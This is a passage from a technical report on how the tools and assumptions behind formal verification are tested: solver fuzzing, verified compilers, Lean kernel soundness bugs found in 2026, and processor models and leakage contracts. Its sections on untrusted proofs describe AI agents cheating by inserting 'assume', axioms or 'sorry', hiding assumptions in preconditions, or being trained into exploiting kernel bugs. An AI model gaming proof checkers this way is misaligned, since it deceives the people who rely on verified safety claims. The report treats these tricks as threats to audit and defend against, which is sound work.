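Some of the best evidence comes from mathematics. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audits five collections of problems used to score AI theorem provers. Each problem has a statement in ordinary language and a translation into Lean. Automatic checkers produced 4,833 findings, and 398 of these came with a certificate that a computer can check, such as a counterexample to the supposed theorem.

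Most of the other findings are warnings about possible faults. For example, Lean defines 2/0 as 0, and 2 − 3 as 0 for natural numbers, so a statement that looks like the textbook version may mean something different. The totals also include 13 overlapping versions of the five collections, and 199 findings concern one collection's practice of stating things as axioms, which a prover could simply cite. FormalMath, the largest collection, gives a cleaner figure of 141 certified findings in 5,560 statements, or about 2.5%. This probably understates the share of faulty statements, because the checkers can't detect a sensible statement of the wrong problem. One Lean statement contained the inequality from the original problem but left out the second half of the task, determining when the two sides are equal.

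Faulty statements can make a prover look worse or better than it is. Researchers corrected 20 statements with certified faults and gave both versions to two provers. Neither prover solved any of the originals, but one solved three of the corrected versions and the other solved two. A fault can also make a problem easier. An AI prover solved problem 124 on a list of Paul Erdős's problems in a weaker form than Erdős had intended. Nobody had noticed the mistranslation until the prover found a trivial proof, so a surprisingly easy proof is a reason to reread the statement.

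Similar doubts arose when OpenAI released solutions to hundreds of open problems in October 2026. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer noted in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that 42% of the 372 results came with complete Lean proofs, but that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. According to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026), about 38 of 290 machine-checked files did not state the theorem in the corresponding paper.

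None of these figures is an error rate for software specifications. Mathematicians can usually compare a formal statement with an agreed original, but an online shop's refund rules may exist only in a vague policy and in what its staff know. Mistakes in specifying such rules could well be more frequent and harder to find.

### Is it the right property?

A specification can pass all these tests and still describe a property that matters little for safety. OSS-Verify mainly proves that programs don't crash, but a payment program can send money to the wrong person without crashing. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that logic bugs like this, in which software breaks the unwritten rules for how it should behave, rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. Some of the fuzz harnesses check more than crashes, such as whether compressing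 and then decompressing data returns the original. Anthropic also used its model to prove that the Linux kernel's zlib code conforms to the published standard for the format, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report.

Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and to name the verified properties instead. That would make it easier to see what a proof leaves out, but somebody would still have to judge whether the omission is dangerous. The shop's 500-dollar rule gives exactly one answer for every request, so it would pass the test for strength. Its hypotheses are not contradictory, and deleting the limit from the checker's code would make the proof fail. The rule would still allow the ten refunds of 499 dollars, which a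 tester would discover only by thinking to try several refunds in a row.

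## How are proof checkers, solvers and compilers tested?

A mistake in the shop's refund rules undermines one theorem, but a mistake in the software that checks proofs or compiles verified source code can undermine every theorem that depends on it. Researchers test these tools with much the same methods they use on ordinary compilers. In 2026, people working with AI models also found several ways to make Lean's kernel accept false statements.

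### From source code to running program

Suppose the shop's engineers write their permission checker in Dafny. As with IronFleet, Dafny and Boogie turn the program into formulas that the solver Z3 checks. A separate compiler translates the same source into a language such as C#, whose own tools produce the executable. Nezamabadi, Myreen and Tan (2025) point out in *Verified VCG and Verified Compiler for Dafny* that nobody has proved either Dafny's verifier or its compiler correct.

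In Lean, a program called the elaborator turns the source into a complete proof in a small core language, and the kernel checks every step.

| Step | Dafny | Lean | Possible effect of a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate the source into logic | The verifier and Boogie | The elaborator | The theorem differs from the one in the source |
| Decide whether the proof is valid | Z3 | The kernel | A false theorem passes |
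| Translate the source into a program | Compiler to C# or another language | Compiler to C | The program differs from the source that was proved |
| Build and run the program | C# tools and runtime | C compiler and Lean runtime | Wrong results, crashes or corrupted memory |

Lean and Dafny differ most in the second row. If Lean's elaborator or one of its proof-search programs produces an invalid proof, the kernel should reject it, so users don't have to trust those programs to be correct. Dafny accepts Z3's result without a proof to recheck, so its users must trust the whole toolchain.

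### Why one false proof is enough

A *soundness fault* is a bug that lets a checker accept a proof of a false statement. According to *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), such bugs in Lean's kernel are rare but do occur, and they can yield a proof of the proposition "False", which should have none. A proof of "False" lets anyone prove anything. Suppose a fault allows proofs of both *P* and not-*P*, and let *Q* be any statement at all:

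1. Since *P* has a proof, so does "*P* or *Q*".
2. Since not-*P* has a proof, *P* can't be the true half.
3. So *Q* has a proof.

*Q* could be "the checker approves no forbidden request", and the proof would go through even for a checker that approves everything.

Even a flawless kernel would show only that a statement follows from the rules of its logic. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) explains why a proved theorem that a program never reaches a bad state must be true if the logic is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction. If the theorem were false, some finite run would reach a bad state, and the logic could prove this by following the run step by step. It would then prove both the theorem and its negation. But consistency is itself an unproved assumption. The kernel faults that people found in 2026 did not involve inconsistent logic; the code implementing the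 logic skipped a check or mishandled a case.

### Fuzzing the solvers

A solver such as Z3 determines whether a formula is *satisfiable*, meaning that some values of its variables make it true. A verifier uses the solver to look for a counterexample. To prove that refunds of more than 500 dollars always need a manager's approval, Dafny in effect uses Z3 to search for such a refund request that the checker could approve without it. If Z3 returns "unsatisfiable", no such request exists and the proof is done. A wrong "unsatisfiable" therefore lets a false theorem pass, whereas a wrong "satisfiable" only makes a true theorem fail.

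For a complicated formula, testers usually don't know the right answer, so they build formulas whose answer they know in advance. Donaldson (2026), in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, illustrates a method called semantic fusion. It starts from two easy formulas:

*x* > 0 ∧ *x* > 1, which is true for *x* = 2

*y* < 0 ∧ *y* < 1, which is true for *y* = −1

The tester adds a variable *z* = *x* + *y*, then replaces one *x* with *z* − *y* and one *y* with *z* − *x*:

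(*x* > 0 ∧ *z* − *y* > 1) ∧ (*z* − *x* < 0 ∧ *y* < 1).

The old values still satisfy the new formula, with *z* = 1, so a solver that answers "unsatisfiable" is wrong, even though the formula looks quite different. To combine two unsatisfiable formulas, the tester joins them with "or" and adds the same equation. The result is also unsatisfiable, so "satisfiable" is the wrong answer.

Users reported fewer than 150 soundness bugs in the SMT solver Z3 between April 2015 and October 2019, before fuzzing campaigns began, and fewer than 50 in another solver, CVC4, in over nine years. *On the Unusual Effectiveness of Type-Aware Operator Mutations for Testing SMT Solvers* (2020), which gives these figures, notes that programs relying on the solvers had exposed nearly all of the known soundness bugs. Mansur, Wüstholz and colleagues ran a fuzzer called STORM on seven mature solvers and found 29 previously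 unknown critical bugs, which they reported in *Detecting Critical Bugs in SMT Solvers Using Blackbox Mutational Fuzzing* (2020).

Other fuzzers compare solvers with each other. Operator mutation swaps one operator in a formula for another that accepts the same types, and reports a bug when two solvers disagree. *Once4All* (2025) uses a language model to write the programs that generate formulas, and also counts any disagreement as a soundness bug. For someone who relies on proofs, this definition is too broad. In one example from the operator study, Z3 answered "satisfiable" for an unsatisfiable formula, which would have wasted some of a verifier user's time but not let a false theorem through. Comparing solvers can also miss bugs, since two solvers can make the same mistake.

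### Verifiers and verified compilers

Several groups, including Donaldson's, have fuzzed Dafny. Nezamabadi and colleagues report that earlier work found soundness bugs in both its verifier and its compiler. Compiler bugs are hard to notice because the source code is correct and has a proof, so reviewing or reverifying it would not reveal them.

Csmith, the generator of random C programs that found the faults in CompCert, also exposed 50 bugs in Frama-C, a tool that analyses C programs. Frama-C in turn exposed bugs in Csmith, which had generated some programs without the single defined meaning they should have had.

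Donaldson's group also tested commercial programs that check whether two hardware designs are equivalent. Their fuzzer, Equifuzz, generates a complicated design that must, by construction, behave like a trivial one. If the checker reports a difference, it is wrong, but this error only rejects a good design. The report often includes the value that the checker wrongly calculated, so the testers then have the checker try to prove that the complicated design produces that value. If it succeeds, it has proved something false. Equifuzz found several faults of both kinds in major commercial tools. Companies use such tools to approve chips for manufacture, but Donaldson is not fully convinced that bugs in verification tools are dangerous in practice.

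Many faults only make a verifier crash. *Crash-free Deductive Verifiers* (2026) lists crashes that a fuzzer caused in VerCors, a verifier for concurrent programs, by giving it inputs that were grammatical but useless as programs. A crash doesn't cause a false claim to be accepted as proved unless another program mistakes the crash for success, as IronFleet's build tool did.

The alternative to testing a tool is to prove it correct, which shrinks the trusted base but doesn't eliminate it. Nezamabadi and colleagues did this for a subset of Dafny. They proved the correctness of the step that generates the formulas to be checked, and of a compiler to CakeML, which already has a verified compiler. They then proved the formulas for their examples in HOL4, a proof assistant, so nobody has to trust Boogie or Z3. Users must still trust HOL4, the ordinary Dafny front end that reads the source, and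 the new formal definition of what Dafny programs mean. That definition differs from Dafny's manual in at least one way. The manual says a new array may contain anything, but the formal definition gives its elements a fixed default value. A proof that relied on the default might not hold for a program built with the ordinary compiler.

CompCert is the best-known tool with such a proof. Donaldson puts it at about 42,000 lines of Coq, of which about 6,000 are the compiler, 4,000 define the languages it handles, and 32,000 are the proof. Users don't have to trust the compiler code, because the proof covers it, or the proof, because Coq's kernel checks it. They do have to trust the definitions of C and of the processor's assembly language. The definitions of the languages in between matter less, because the proof links each stage to the next and only C and assembly appear in the final theorem.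 Users must also trust Coq's kernel, the translator from Coq to OCaml, the OCaml compiler and runtime, and the preprocessor, assembler and linker that run before and after CompCert. Compiling random programs and running the machine code on a real processor can test many of these parts together. Csmith revealed the missing size limit in CompCert's PowerPC model this way.

### A proof checker with thirteen bugs

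Engineers can avoid trusting a solver by having it output a proof that a small checker then verifies. This helps only if the checker is correct, and a checker inside an extension to Linux was incorrect.

Linux lets users load small programs, called eBPF programs, into its kernel. A built-in analysis checks that each program is safe, but it rejects many safe programs because it can't follow how their variables are related. With the eBPF Certificate Framework (BCF), a solver outside the kernel can supply the missing proof, and a checker of about 5,000 lines of C examines it. In *Keel*, Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (2026) describe 13 bugs they found in this checker while trying to formalize it. Some of its algebraic rules were wrong, and some reads went past the end of memory. For certain proof steps, the checker read the premises but accepted any conclusion the user supplied. The researchers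 showed that a forged proof could get an unsafe program into the kernel.

They replaced BCF's checker with Keel, which they verified in Lean. Keel accepted every certificate that BCF's checker accepted in a collection of 1,891, as well as 16 valid ones that BCF's checker rejected, and it rejected the forgeries. They also ran differential tests with 64 million fuzzed certificates. They list what Keel's users must still trust: the built-in Linux analysis that states what needs proving, the definitions of bit arithmetic and of C, the description of the Linux functions that Keel calls, the program that prints the verified code as C, and the C compiler. The list omits Lean's kernel, which checked the proofs and on which everything else depends.

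### False proofs in Rocq and Lean

In March 2026, Tristan Stérin used Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, to look for soundness faults in proof kernels. The experiment produced seven proofs of falsehood in Rocq and none in Lean's official kernel. The two searches had unequal help from experts, so the results don't show that Lean's kernel was sounder. Finding nothing in Lean also turned out to be weak evidence of soundness. On 22 July, Lean's developers released version 4.32.1 to fix a soundness fault that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. According to the release notes (Lean, 2026), only a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel could exploit the fault, and such a program already had cruder ways to cheat.

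The next fault was more serious. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof, as did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust.

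Leo de Moura's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* (2026) attributes this to two unrelated bugs. The one in Lean's kernel involved nested data types, such as a tree whose nodes contain lists of trees, which the kernel handles by building a simplified auxiliary type. If a parameter of the original type was never used, the auxiliary type omitted it, and the kernel never checked what had been supplied for it. Nanoda checked this but omitted a check on expressions that extract a field from a structure. Kumar's proof was built so that the old nanoda would accept the part Lean's kernel ignored. Kumar considers the timing of the two discoveries a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the report of nanoda's bug. The notes for Lean 4.32.2 (2026), which fixed the kernel on 28 July, confirm that the fault affected even the recommended procedure for checking untrusted proofs.

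The notes for Lean 4.33 list fixes for three further soundness faults, one of which also affected the recommended procedure. In September 2026, version 4.34 closed three more ways to prove "False". Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported them, using the company's internal models. For five of the faults, the table shows which other defences would have caught them.

| Fault | Fixed in | What would have caught it |
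|---|---|---|
| Missing check on definitions that Lean keeps opaque | 4.32.1 | Checking in a separate process |
| Unchecked parameter (the Collatz disproof) | 4.32.2 | An up-to-date nanoda, but not lean4lean, which had the same fault |
| Stored comparisons whose results depended on earlier questions | 4.34 | Nanoda |
| Test that answered "no" where it should have rejected the proof | 4.34 | Probably lean4lean, but not nanoda |
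| Counter overflow in Lean's runtime | 4.34 | Any checker that doesn't use Lean's runtime |

These faults came partly from efforts to make checking faster. *Lean4Lean* reports that nobody found a soundness bug in Lean 3's kernel during its entire history. Lean 4's developers added nested data types, direct field access and fast arithmetic on large numbers to the kernel. The Collatz disproof exploited nested types in one checker and field access in the other. Version 4.34 also does not accept older releases of GMP, an outside library for large-number arithmetic, because their bugs could lead to false proofs. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* mentions soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants as well.

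Lean's developers say the three faults fixed in version 4.34 need deliberately constructed input, so engineers who write their own proofs are very unlikely to trigger them by accident. The risk is greater if the proofs come from an AI agent that was rewarded in training for every proof the kernel accepted. One of the two people behind a September 2026 wager, *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, expects such training to teach models to exploit Lean, and notes that OpenAI's models may have found some of the reported bugs by cheating rather than by looking for them. No published case shows an agent exploiting Lean to get a false safety proof accepted.

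### When compiled code disagrees with its definition

A Lean function has a logical definition, which theorems are about, and compiled code, which runs. For some basic functions, the developers wrote the two separately to make the compiled code fast. In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* described a string function whose two versions gave different results. When asked for a piece of text at an extremely distant position, the logical definition returned the empty string, while the compiled code returned the entire original string. The fault was in every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1.

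The security firm turned this into a mock proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Lean allows a proof to run compiled code and accept the result as an axiom, so one calculation "proved" that the piece was empty and another "proved" that it was not. Any theorem follows from that contradiction. The kernel was not at fault, because the proof explicitly relied on the compiler.

The disagreement matters even to people who never use compiled code in proofs. If the shop's checker had called this function, its theorem would have been about the empty string, while the running program processed the whole text. Differential testing is a good way to find this kind of fault, provided the inputs include extreme values.

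### Checking proofs from an untrusted author

Lean files can contain programs that run while Lean processes them, and these can redefine Lean's own commands. A malicious file could therefore make a harmless-looking theorem mean something else. To guard against this, the reviewer writes the theorem in a trusted file, and a tool called Comparator processes the untrusted proof in a sandbox and exports the result as non-executable data. Comparator then compares the exported theorem with the trusted one, and a kernel checks the proof from the exported data. This prevents any attack that depends on sharing a process with the kernel, but not the Collatz disproof, because that fault was in how the kernel handled the data.

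An agent can also cheat openly by assuming what it can't prove. Dafny has an "assume" statement, which makes the verifier take a condition as given. An agent that can't show that a refund stays within the limit could insert that condition as an assumption, and verification would succeed. In Lean, the equivalents are axioms and "sorry", a placeholder for a missing proof. Rute (2025), discussing AI-written proofs on a Lean forum, estimates that every axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust.

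An audit can find these because both languages can list the assumptions a proof depends on. In the mock proof of Fermat's theorem, the list included an extra axiom, which showed that the proof relied on compiled code. The audit should use the exported data, since a malicious file could tamper with the command that prints the list. Whatever remains on the list belongs in the trusted base, where testers can examine it. But an agent can also hide an assumption in a precondition, like the one that concealed SP1's JALR fault. A precondition is part of the theorem, so it doesn't appear among the axioms, and somebody has to read the theorem to find it.

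Fonseca and colleagues advise that verification tools should fail safe. This applies to proof-checker kernels too, and one of the faults fixed in Lean 4.34 violated it. Lean's kernel has to determine whether certain expressions are propositions. When it could not, it treated them as non-propositions and skipped a safeguard. It now rejects the proof instead. Keel also rejects the proof when it runs out of memory or exceeds its time limit, so the worst outcome is that Linux refuses a safe program.

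### What two checkers add

Lean (2026) encourages people to write independent kernels because disagreements between kernels expose bugs that running one alone would not reveal. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public website run by Lean, tests these kernels on a shared set of proofs. In late November 2026 it listed 36 checkers, some of them variants of one another, written in languages that included Haskell, COBOL and TeX. Fifteen of them, including the official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean, rejected all 97 invalid proofs. The developers can see the tests and fix whatever bugs they reveal, so a perfect score is weaker evidence of correctness than it would be on unseen tests. Running a second checker can take little computing time. The fastest one checked Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, in about a minute of computing time, compared with 34 minutes for the official kernel.

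The Collatz disproof shows why multiplying the checkers' error rates is a mistake. Suppose each of two checkers wrongly accepts one faulty proof in a million. If the faulty proofs were honest mistakes and the checkers failed independently, both would accept only one in 10¹². But an attacker can search for one exploitable bug in each checker and combine the two in a single proof. If each checker independently has a 50% chance of containing a bug that the attacker can find, the chance that the attacker can get a false proof past both is 25%, so the second checker reduces the risk by a factor of two instead of a million.

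Even the 25% figure assumes that the bugs are independent, and the faults of 2026 give reason to doubt that. Lean4lean had the same nested-type bug as the official kernel because its developers had copied that part of the design. Nanoda was written separately and in another language, but still shared a fault that version 4.34 fixed. In the arena, six checkers accept the same invalid proof, although two pairs of them are variants. Some parts of Lean's logic are hard to implement, so different people get them wrong.

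A second checker therefore adds most when it works differently from the first. For example, lean-inductive-models translates Lean's complicated data types into simpler ones and checks the translation. It caught both exploits that an OpenAI agent built from the stored-comparison fault. Updates also matter, since the version of nanoda that accepted the Collatz disproof was only a week out of date.

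Human reviewers provide a further check. The wager's participants say that everyone who reviewed the Collatz disproof spotted the cheating, as did Claude. They have bet $256 on whether this will last. One expects that within a year, an AI-written proof will pass Comparator and then mislead experienced Lean users for at least 48 hours. The other thinks Lean gives reviewers too many ways to inspect a suspicious proof for that to happen. For example, if a reviewer writes out the malformed data type from the Collatz disproof as ordinary source code, Lean's elaborator rejects it before it reaches the kernel.

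## How are hardware assumptions tested?

Even a proof about machine code, like those in OSS-Verify, applies to a model of the processor. Relying on such a proof usually involves up to five assumptions about the hardware, and each needs a different kind of test.

| Assumption | What could go wrong for the shop's permission checker | Main test |
|---|---|---|
| Each instruction does what the model specifies | The comparison with the 500-dollar limit branches the wrong way | Run test programs on the model and on real processors |
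| Memory shared between cores behaves as modelled | Two cores both pay the same refund | Litmus tests |
| Timing reveals no secrets | Another program on the machine learns the key that authorizes payments | Leakage-contract testing |
| The platform is configured correctly | Another device overwrites the checker's memory | Search a model of the platform for attacks and try them on the real one |
| The chip has no defect | The checker computes "allow" instead of "deny" | Repeated tests of machines in service |

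### Do instructions do what the model specifies?

Arm, whose processor designs are in most smartphones, used to specify its instructions in English and in informal code meant for human readers. *Trustworthy Specifications of ARM v8-A and v8-M System Level Architecture* (Reid, 2016) describes a five-year project to turn this material into a specification that a computer can run. Arm could then test the specification with the same programs it uses to test new processors. The 64-bit architecture had more than 11,000 of these programs, totaling 2.5 billion instructions. The specification passed every test of ordinary instructions and at least 98% of the tests in each category of system features, such as memory protection.

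One failure revealed that the English text and the informal code disagreed. The test had originally followed the code, but Arm's simulator followed the English, and somebody had changed the test to match the simulator. Arm's architects confirmed that the code was right, so the text, the test and the simulator all needed correcting. Agreement between a test and a simulator is weak evidence if people have adjusted one to fit the other.

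Reid also compared the specification with the designs of five processors then in development. But the test results leave out debugging and multiprocessor features, which account for almost half of Arm's tests.

To use such a specification in a proof, engineers need it in the language of their proof assistant. Sail is a language for describing instruction sets, and its tools turn one description into both an emulator and definitions for several proof assistants. Sewell (2019) reports in *Fixing the Foundations with Semantics and Capabilities* that a Sail model translated from Arm's own specification can boot Linux. Booting Linux is a useful check, but it exercises only some of the instructions.

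Other proofs use unofficial models of Arm processors, so they depend on those models matching Arm's specification. *Taming an Authoritative Armv8 ISA Specification* (2022) addresses this for the model behind the verified CakeML compiler. *Validation of Abstract Side-Channel Models for Computer Architectures* (Nemati, Buiras and colleagues, 2020) reports a fault in a widely used Arm model for the proof assistant HOL4. The instruction CBNZ should jump if a number is not zero, but in the model it jumped if the number was zero. A proof about code containing CBNZ would have described a program that took the opposite branch.

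### Litmus tests for shared memory

A *litmus test* is a tiny program for two or more cores, together with a question about which results are possible. Suppose the shop runs its checker on two cores, and both receive a request to refund the same order. Each core has a flag, *x* or *y*, that starts at 0. To avoid paying twice, each core sets its own flag to 1, then reads the other core's flag, and pays only if that flag is still 0.

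| Core 1 | Core 2 |
|---|---|
| Write 1 to *x* | Write 1 to *y* |
| Read *y* | Read *x* |

Under sequential consistency, the simplest memory model, the cores take turns and every write takes effect immediately. At least one core must then read 1, because each core writes before it reads. The last of the four steps is therefore a read, and both flags are 1 by then.

Ordinary x86 and Arm processors can still return 0 for both reads. A core puts its write in a private queue, called a store buffer, and carries on without waiting. Both reads can then happen before either write reaches shared memory, so the customer gets two refunds. A proof that used the simple model would have wrongly ruled this out. Programmers can prevent the double refund with a barrier instruction between the write and the read, which makes the core wait.

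The result of a litmus test depends on tiny differences in timing, so testers run each test many times and look for results that the model forbids. Reid mentions a model of Arm's instructions and memory that its developers compared with real processors in 8,400 tests. A result that never appears in testing may still be possible. Arm's rules may permit behaviour that today's chips never show but next year's will, so a proof should rely on the rules and not on what testers observed.

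### Leakage contracts and what Spectre revealed

A program can reveal a secret through how long it takes to run. *Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts* (Reineke, 2026) gives the example of a simple processor that takes 32 cycles to divide, but only one cycle if the divisor is 0 or 1. Anyone who can time the program learns something about the divisor.

A *leakage contract* lists what each instruction may reveal to an observer. For this processor, it would state that a division may reveal whether the divisor is 0 or 1. Engineers can then prove that a program reveals no secrets under the contract, and separately test the hardware assumption that the processor reveals nothing beyond it. If that assumption holds, the program is safe on that processor against the kind of attacker the contract covers.

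Before 2018, many cryptographers in effect used a contract under which code counted as safe if it did not branch on secrets, use secrets to choose memory addresses, or pass secrets to instructions whose duration varies. The Spectre attacks showed that code could follow these rules and still leak secrets.

Modern processors predict which way a branch will go and start executing instructions on that path before the branch condition has been computed. If the prediction was wrong, they discard the results. Suppose a program reads item *i* of a list only if *i* is within the list, and then uses the value it read to choose an address in a second list. If *i* is too large, the program should read nothing, but a processor that predicts wrongly reads whatever lies past the end of the first list, perhaps a password, and fetches the corresponding part of the second list. It discards both results, but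 the fetched data stay in the cache, a small fast memory for recently used data. An attacker can time later reads to find out which part was fetched, and so learn something about the password.

Earlier models left out instructions that a processor runs and then undoes. The false assumption that these instructions leak nothing was never listed, so reviewers and testers had no statement to question or check. *Beyond Over-Protection* (2023) notes that models without these instructions are unsound, and that no general model of them covers every processor.

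The theorems about these models remained true, but many no longer justified the claim that a verified program or kernel did not leak secrets on a real processor. Nemati and colleagues point out that attacks can succeed even against formally verified software if the processor model is unsound. The seL4 developers' claim covered only the channels in their model, so Spectre did not contradict it. Proofs that a program computes the right answer also still held, because discarded instructions don't change a program's results. The shop's checker would still not approve a forbidden refund, but an attacker who used Spectre to steal the payment key could bypass the checker.

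### Testing a processor against its contract

Revizor, a tool presented by Oleksenko, Fetzer and colleagues (2021), in *Revizor*, tests commercial processors without access to their designs. It works as follows:

1. The testers write the contract as a modified emulator, which runs a program and records everything the contract allows to leak. The result is a contract trace.
2. Revizor generates a short random program and many random inputs.
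3. It runs the program on the emulator and groups the inputs that have the same contract trace. An attacker should not be able to tell the inputs in a group apart.
4. It runs the program on the real processor with the same inputs and measures which parts of the cache each run used. This is the hardware trace.
5. If two inputs in the same group have different hardware traces, the processor has leaked something that the contract does not permit.

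In symbols, for every program *P*, every pair of inputs *D* and *D*′, and every hidden state *C* of the processor, the contract requires that

Contract(*P*, *D*) = Contract(*P*, *D*′) → Hardware(*P*, *D*, *C*) = Hardware(*P*, *D*′, *C*).

Suppose a contract permits only the addresses used in normal execution to leak. A program reads address 100 + *x*, and then reads address 200 + *y* if *y* is less than 10 (all numbers are hexadecimal). Let *x* be 10, and let *y* be 20 in one run and 30 in the other. Normal execution skips the second read, so the contract trace is 110 in both runs. But if the processor wrongly guesses that *y* is less than 10, the hardware traces are 110, 220 and 110, 230, and the difference between them reveals *y*.

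The processor's predictions also depend on what it ran before, which could cause false alarms. Revizor therefore swaps the two inputs' positions in the sequence of runs and ignores the difference if it stays with the position rather than the input.

On two Intel processors, Revizor found Spectre and three other known types of leak in under two hours on average. It also disproved an assumption behind some proposed defences, that writes leave the cache unchanged until the processor is certain to keep them. Revizor can find a leak without testers first naming its cause, so it can expose some missing assumptions. But testers still have to choose what to measure, and cache measurements won't reveal a leak through power consumption.

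Scam-V, the tool that exposed the CBNZ fault, takes a similar approach on Arm processors, using a solver to compute pairs of inputs that the model treats as equivalent. Its developers used it on a Raspberry Pi 3 to test a cache model that they expected to be correct. Random programs produced no counterexamples in 20,256 experiments, but this turned out to be weak evidence for the model. Programs made up mostly of memory reads produced 5 counterexamples in 23,120 experiments, and programs aimed at a suspected effect produced 16 in 23,290. One cause was that the processor sometimes removes data from the cache before it needs the space, which was undocumented.

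Nemati and colleagues also described this processor, the Cortex-A53, as resistant to Spectre because it did not execute instructions speculatively. According to Reineke, an extended version of Scam-V later found a vulnerability linked to speculative execution in the same processor.

### Recent results

Oleksenko, Solt and colleagues (2025), in *Enter, Exit, Page Fault, Leak*, extended Revizor to test whether processors keep programs isolated from each other. They tested the boundaries between an operating system and its users, and between virtual machines, which let several cloud customers share one computer. Over 88 machine-days, they ran almost 30 million programs on six Intel and AMD processors. They found all six known leaks that their set-up could reveal, and four new ones. The most serious, on an AMD Zen 4 processor, let one virtual machine read another's recently used memory a bit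 at a time. AMD has issued countermeasures. Two less serious leaks contradicted AMD's claim that its processors were not vulnerable to attacks of that type.

The researchers also tested repairs. One early Linux patch for a leak through the division unit did not work, and developers nearly merged it before a review by the security community led them to replace it. Countermeasures are therefore worth testing even when their designers understand the leak.

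Another line of work derives contracts automatically. *Synthesis of Sound and Precise Leakage Contracts for Open-Source RISC-V Processors* (2025) presents a tool that produced contracts for six open-source processors, each in less than 48 hours, and proved that the designs comply with them. Outsiders can't do this for commercial processors because the designs are secret. In *Automated Template-free Synthesis of Instruction-Centric Leakage Contracts for Black-Box CPUs*, Moreno Sánchez, Patrignani and colleagues (2026) instead learn a contract from tests. Their tool starts with an empty contract, uses Revizor or Scam-V to find a leak, adds a clause that covers it, and repeats until it finds no more. The resulting contract covers every leak that the tests exposed, but a program that is safe under it could still leak in a way the tests missed.

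*AMuLeT* (2025) applies Revizor's method to simulated processors, so chip designers can also check a defence against Spectre before the chip is made.

### Checking the platform's configuration

An instruction-set model usually omits the rest of the chip, such as network devices and the circuits that control access to memory. Software must configure these parts correctly, and their manuals can run to thousands of pages. *Sockeye* (Fiedler, Häussermann and colleagues, 2025) presents a language for turning the relevant parts of a manual into a formal model. Engineers add the intended configuration and a security property, and a solver searches for a sequence of actions that violates the property.

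The researchers modelled eight platforms and found a serious vulnerability in the ThunderX-1, a 48-core server chip. The chip is supposed to keep secure memory out of reach of ordinary programs, and special registers define which regions are secure. The solver found an attack in two steps:

1. An ordinary program writes to one of these registers and opens a region to itself.
2. It overwrites secure memory in that region.

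The manual permitted the first step, and tests confirmed that real chips allow it. The manufacturer found the same fault in its current OCTEON processors and issued a fix.

When the researchers added the missing check to a simplified model, the solver found no two-step attack. To rule out longer attacks, they proved an invariant that implies the secure memory is safe. They completed four such proofs on three of the platforms.

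A manual can also make hardware look less secure than it is. On the Raspberry Pi Pico 2, a small microcontroller, the solver found an attack that worked according to the manual. When the researchers tried it, the chip silently ignored a write that the attack needed. One of their proofs about the Pico 2 relies on this test result, which contradicts the manual.

Fiedler and colleagues transcribed the manuals by hand, and some passages were ambiguous. Their models also complete each memory request before starting the next, so they would miss an attack that needs two requests to overlap.

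### Chips that compute wrong results

The tests described so far check a chip's design or configuration. An individual chip can also have a manufacturing defect that makes it return wrong answers without crashing or reporting an error. Engineers call this *silent data corruption*. Facebook's paper *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021) describes hundreds of such processors and reports that their errors were repeatable, unlike the random ones that radiation causes.

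*Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) estimates that about 1,000 in every million chips in Google's data centres silently corrupt data. Across 11 platforms, the rate ranged from 318 to 1,857 per million. These are lower bounds, since the tests miss some defective chips. When Google ran tests on known defective processors from two platforms, the median rate was about one wrong output every 51 days of checking (820,000 per billion hours).

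Manufacturers test each chip for a few minutes at most. On one large Google platform, a few days of further testing before deployment caught only 12% of the defective machines. Tests during idle time or maintenance found another 29%, investigations of crashes and other suspicious events found 49%, and checks built into Google's software services found the last 10%. Some chips pass their tests when new and become faulty in use, so the assumption that the hardware works correctly needs testing for as long as the machine is in service.

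Defects differ from chip to chip, so repeating a computation on a second machine can expose errors. The shop could run each permission check on two machines and issue a refund only if both return "allow". Its engineers could also recheck their proof on a second computer, in case the first had a defect that made the proof kernel accept an invalid step.

### What these tests cannot cover

A test result applies to the chips and firmware tested. Proofs for one Arm processor may not apply to another, because some instructions that are well defined on Arm's larger processors are unpredictable on its microcontrollers. Results can differ even between apparently identical chips. Oleksenko and colleagues found possible leaks on an older AMD processor, but AMD could not reproduce them with an equivalent processor, firmware and operating system. Engineers should record the exact versions they tested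 and repeat the tests after a firmware update.

Testers of commercial processors also can't directly set or read much of the internal state, such as the records the processor uses to guess branches. Nor can they measure how much of the design their programs have exercised. As a rough substitute, Revizor's developers count combinations of instructions that are likely to cause guessing. In 4% of cases in the 2025 study, repeat runs with new random programs missed a leak that the tool had already found. The study also left out attacks in which one program trains the processor to guess wrongly in another. *Detecting speculative leaks with compositional semantics* (2026) notes that testing of this kind cannot establish that a processor has no leaks.

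Physical attacks need a separate argument, because someone with access to the machine could change its voltage, heat it or attach a probe, pushing the processor outside the conditions that its manual and all these tests cover. The shop would have to rely on locked server rooms or tamper-resistant hardware, and on evidence that those protections work.

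## How are the assumptions behind neural network proofs tested?

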